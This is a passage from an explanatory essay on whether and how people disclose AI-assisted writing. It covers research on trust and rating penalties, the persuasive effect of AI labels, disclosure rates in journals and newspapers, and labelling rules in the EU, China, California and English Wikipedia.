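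Softer wording didn't remove the penalty. Trust still fell when people said AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed it. It fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less, research finds*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) therefore suggest that disclosure may be the better policy, at least for people likely to be found out.

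In a later test of this kind, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who knew about ChatGPT would be less trusting about 63% of the time. With so few participants, the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice as large.

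People who knew about ChatGPT also rated the director's conduct as less typical, less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think these impressions cause the loss of trust, beginning with the feeling that the behaviour is unusual. If so, the loss should shrink as using AI becomes normal. But they measured the impressions without changing them one at a time, so the sequence they propose is still a theory.

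The people who saw the spinning wheel presumably assumed that the director had written the letter himself. So some of the trust he lost by disclosing was trust he would have kept only because they were mistaken. That makes the penalty fairer than it first appears, but it is still just as strong a reason not to disclose.

### What a label does to the text

Disclosure also lowers people's ratings of the writing itself. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments in which people rated creative writing by ChatGPT, with or without being told that AI was involved. Lewis (2026) reports 27,491 participants in total in *Selling Advice*. The average drop in ratings was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Neither presenting the AI as more human nor presenting the work as a collaboration reliably reduced the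 drop. The researchers collected the data between March 2023 and June 2024, when chatbots were newer to most people.

A smaller and more recent experiment seems to give a different result. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude. The story appeared under a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.72 when the story was attributed to a human, 4.52 when it was attributed to Claude and 4.37 when no author was named. None of the differences was statistically significant.

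The two results are compatible. A 6.2% drop from 4.72 would be about 0.29 points, and chance alone could easily move the difference by that much in a study of this size. Still, a writer deciding whether to disclose chooses between an AI label and no label, and the unlabelled stories did slightly worse here. The average also doesn't show that readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it, while readers who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

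The label had a much larger effect on how long people thought the story had taken to write. Typical estimates were 148 minutes for the human author, 75 with no author named and six for Claude. The woman who received the condolence note wanted to know something close to this, and an honest label would have corrected her belief that the manager had spent time finding the words.

The label could also have made readers underestimate his work, if he had in fact rejected two drafts and rewritten the ending. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) were willing to disclose their AI use if they could explain how little they had used it, but feared that a bare label would suggest they had done no work. The amount of detail also matters in news articles, and *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that not every disclosure lowered trust.

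Readers can also miss a label. Todasco and Cesare originally recruited 300 people to read a story of only about 200 words, and 43 of them couldn't correctly say afterwards whom the study had named as the story's author.

### Knowing the source without changing one's mind

Labels do less to protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o arguing for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or said nothing about its source. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The rise differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, and the data rule out a difference of more than about two points either way.

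Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Without a label, 39% thought that a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. The label therefore gave readers accurate information that most of them would otherwise have lacked, and they found the argument just as convincing as people who saw no label. That is a reasonable response to a good argument, but the word "expert" may also have contributed by making the AI sound well qualified, and so may the choice of issues on which few people had firm views.

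The results are less reassuring for factual claims. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults thought a text was less accurate when it had an AI label. A label that lowers belief in every text that has it helps only if those texts are less accurate than unlabelled ones. It may also make people trust unlabelled falsehoods more, because they assume a human wrote them.

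Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight posts about food and health, all written by GPT-4, including both true and false claims. Some carried a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The warning made the true posts seem less credible and the false ones more credible.

That result may partly reflect how the researchers chose the posts. In an earlier test of credibility, the false posts they kept had scored between 1.5 and 2.5 out of 5, and the true ones above 3.5. This left little room for the false posts to fall or the true ones to rise. A label that only made people less sure of their own judgment would pull both groups towards the middle. Even so, nothing in the experiment suggests that the warning helped people tell true posts from false ones.

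### How often people disclose

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 scientific journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, which nearly always required disclosure. The researchers also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 statements that AI had helped with the writing.

Disclosure of AI help rose from about one paper in 10,000 in early 2023 to about one in 230 two years later. By then, He and Bu estimated, about 40 papers showed signs of AI writing for each one that disclosed it, which would put the true share of papers with AI writing near 17%. The estimate comes from word statistics across many papers and can't distinguish an abstract that AI polished from one it invented. Some authors may also have disclosed in a cover letter that readers never see. But two-thirds of the disclosures came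 from journals with policies, roughly those journals' share of the total, so having a policy seems to have made little difference.

Disclosure statements were far more common at two computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found them in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. Some of the statements say that no AI was used, so the share of papers that disclosed using AI is lower. Still, the figures show that people will fill in a statement where colleagues expect one and using AI is ordinary, as Schilke and Reimann's theory would predict.

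Less encouragingly, the authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code, whereas the 109 researchers whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed cared more about disclosure when AI had proposed hypotheses or generated data. Authors may mention polishing most often because it is the most common use, but it is also the easiest use to admit.

Newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through the detector Pangram, which flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly machine-written. They read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different paper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. One flagged source was a popular advice column.

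Two of the researchers work for Pangram, and all the results depend on its verdicts. But Pangram's mistakes probably don't explain the results, because it flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. Readers also had a practical reason to want to know which articles were machine-written. The researchers found invented or false claims in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram flagged as fully machine-written, and in five of 100 that it judged to be human.

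When disclosure is rare, readers also learn almost nothing from a missing label. Suppose half of all articles are machine-written and one in 20 of those carries a label. An article without a label is then still 49% likely to be machine-written. If nine in ten machine-written articles carried a label, the figure would be 9%.

### When silence pays

A person who has used a chatbot can disclose it and lose some trust, or stay silent and risk losing more. Suppose they lose an amount of trust D if they disclose and E if they are exposed, and the chance of exposure is p. If they stay silent, they lose pE on average, which is less than D whenever p is less than D/E.

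In an invented example, disclosing AI use lowers trust by 18 points and being exposed lowers it by 36. Staying silent loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 50%. An applicant who sends an experienced editor an unedited chatbot letter full of tells might face a 60% chance of exposure, for an expected loss of 21.6 points, so disclosure is the better choice. If the developer removes the tells and the chance falls to 20%, the expected loss from silence is only 7.2 points, so the applicant has more reason to stay silent despite being no less honest than before.

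For most messages, writers probably already benefited from not disclosing AI use, since few readers would have recognised the text as AI-written or thought to ask. Removing the stylistic signs changes the incentive to disclose mainly for people who write to editors, teachers and others who knew what to look for. Those readers are also the most likely to use a detector, which still works when the signs have been only lightly suppressed.

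The calculation also changes for someone who sends many texts to the same people. If each text has a 2% chance of revealing that the writer used AI, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is about 87%, and that one may make readers doubt all the others. A manager who writes to the same team every week therefore has more reason to disclose the use of AI than a stranger sending a single letter.

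Many people disclose their AI use because they think they should, whatever the consequences, but some fear how others will react. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes that some writers hide their use because they expect others to value the work less.

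Students may have particular reason to worry about disclosure. The University of Economics – Varna summarises research by Matthew Vetter and colleagues in which students who disclosed using AI were more likely to face accusations than those who hid it. Students who disclose may also use AI more heavily, which would explain some of the accusations. Even so, students who hear of this finding are unlikely to think disclosure is safe.

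Schilke and Reimann conclude that if an institution requires disclosure but doesn't check, only honest writers suffer the penalty. They recommend strict enforcement, with detectors if necessary. That enforcement would again require evidence in the text that the writer didn't put there deliberately.

### What the law requires

Several laws now require disclosure, but they bind different people and don't all cover text.

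| Rule | Who must act | What text it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: tell people they are dealing with an AI | Provider | Conversations with the system | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: mark output so that machines can detect it | Provider | Most generated text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| EU: label published text | Deployer | Text informing the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
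| China: labelling measures | Provider, platform and the user who publishes | Generated text | 1 September 2025 |
| California: AI Transparency Act | Large providers | None (images, video and sound only) | 2 August 2026 |
| California: bot law | Whoever uses the bot | Online messages meant to sell something or sway a vote | 1 July 2019 |

None of these rules mentions dashes, stock phrases or any other feature of style. A developer may remove every stylistic sign of AI writing without breaking the rules, and would not satisfy them just by leaving those signs in.

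### Europe's three duties

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is a person or organisation that uses one professionally. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither.

The first duty is to design systems that talk to people so that those people learn, no later than the first exchange, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply to certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, or where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Writing style may affect whether the second exception applies. The maker of a support bot that writes like a stereotypical chatbot might argue that it is obviously an AI. That argument is weaker once the bot writes naturally, so removing the stylistic signs of AI can make a notice more necessary.

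The second duty is why watermarks have spread. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, video and sound in a machine-readable form, as far as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply to systems that only assist with "standard editing" or don't substantially alter what the user put in, so a tool that corrects the commas in a letter someone wrote needn't mark it. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the dates as amended by the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and newer ones had to comply from the start. That deadline probably explains why OpenAI announced its watermark in October and Mistral published its own on 2 December.

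Only the third duty requires a visible label on ordinary prose. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if somebody holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has been through human review or editorial control. A newspaper can therefore have a chatbot write an article about the local hospital, get an editor to check it, and publish it without a label. The exception makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has taken responsibility for the text, but it is much less helpful to readers who want to know who wrote it. The industry federation FEDIL adds in its *AI Act update* that publishers don't have to label what they published before August.

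A company that built Karen would probably count as Karen's provider and would have to tell the grieving woman that Karen is an AI. The manager who sent the condolence note wouldn't have to tell her anything, because she isn't talking to the chatbot he used and a private letter isn't published. His note may carry a watermark that she can't read.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final code on 10 June. The code gives providers and deployers practical steps for meeting their duties under Article 50. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50. On 20 July, the Commission also adopted guidelines on the scope of these duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

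### China and California

China issued its labelling measures in March 2025, and they took effect that September. They go further than Article 50 because they apply at each step from the chatbot to the reader. Providers of writing and chat services must add a visible label, such as a line at the beginning or end of a text, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell readers what they find. Users who post machine-written text must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

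The measures have a gap for text. Metadata is attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a message. A user can also ask the provider for a version without the visible label, and the provider may agree if it explains the user's duties and keeps a record for at least six months. Disclosure then depends on the user's honesty or on the platform's ability to detect machine text by other means. A platform that detects such text must label it as suspected AI content, a label much like the red warning that Lin and Zhang tested before the measures existed.

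California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI-generated images, video and sound, but not to text. It requires the largest providers to put hidden disclosures in this content, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later postponed its start to August 2026.

The state's older bot law does cover written messages. It forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell them something or influence their vote. Clearly stating that the account is a bot avoids liability. Karen's owners would risk liability if the woman lived in Los Angeles, since they want to sell her something. The law would not apply if Karen were only meant to keep her company. A separate law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, fills part of that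 gap. It requires operators to give notice wherever a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human, so, as in Europe, the duty to disclose is stronger when the writing seems more human.

### Wikipedia's ban

English Wikipedia prohibits most machine text instead of labelling it. On 20 March 2026 its volunteer editors adopted a policy against using language models to generate or rewrite articles. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. The previous guideline covered only new articles written from scratch. The policy's stated reason is that machine text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that complaints about such text were overwhelming the editors.

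Wikipedia's rules against AI-generated content have two exceptions. Editors may use a model to help with translation. They may also ask it to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes the wording of these exceptions.

The policy applies to the person who edits the page, not to the company that made the model. It also gives that person no reason to disclose, because admitting that a chatbot wrote an article means admitting to breaking the rule. Enforcement therefore depends on other editors noticing the chatbot's text.

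Under the exceptions, an article that Claude has translated may contain the model's characteristic phrases and watermark throughout and still follow the rules. A stylistic sign or a watermark therefore can't prove a breach without some knowledge of how the editor worked.

Editors can still check whether the article is any good. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new contributors, spot-checked those contributors' citations to make sure that the sources existed. That test works on any text, even if a model has learned to avoid dashes. But it is slow, and stylistic signs used to help editors decide which articles to check. Wiki Education's staff, for example, had noticed more and more articles with bold words and bulleted lists in odd places.

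Imagine that 50 of 1,000 new articles cite sources that don't exist and that volunteers have time to check 100. If they pick at random, they will find about five. If they use visible signs of AI writing to pick from a group in which three in ten articles cite such sources, they will find about 30. As the signs become rarer, editors will need more volunteers, or software that picks out articles for a person to check. An article in which a chatbot accurately reports real sources breaks Wikipedia's rule but lacks the faults that led Wikipedia to make it, and will probably survive either way.
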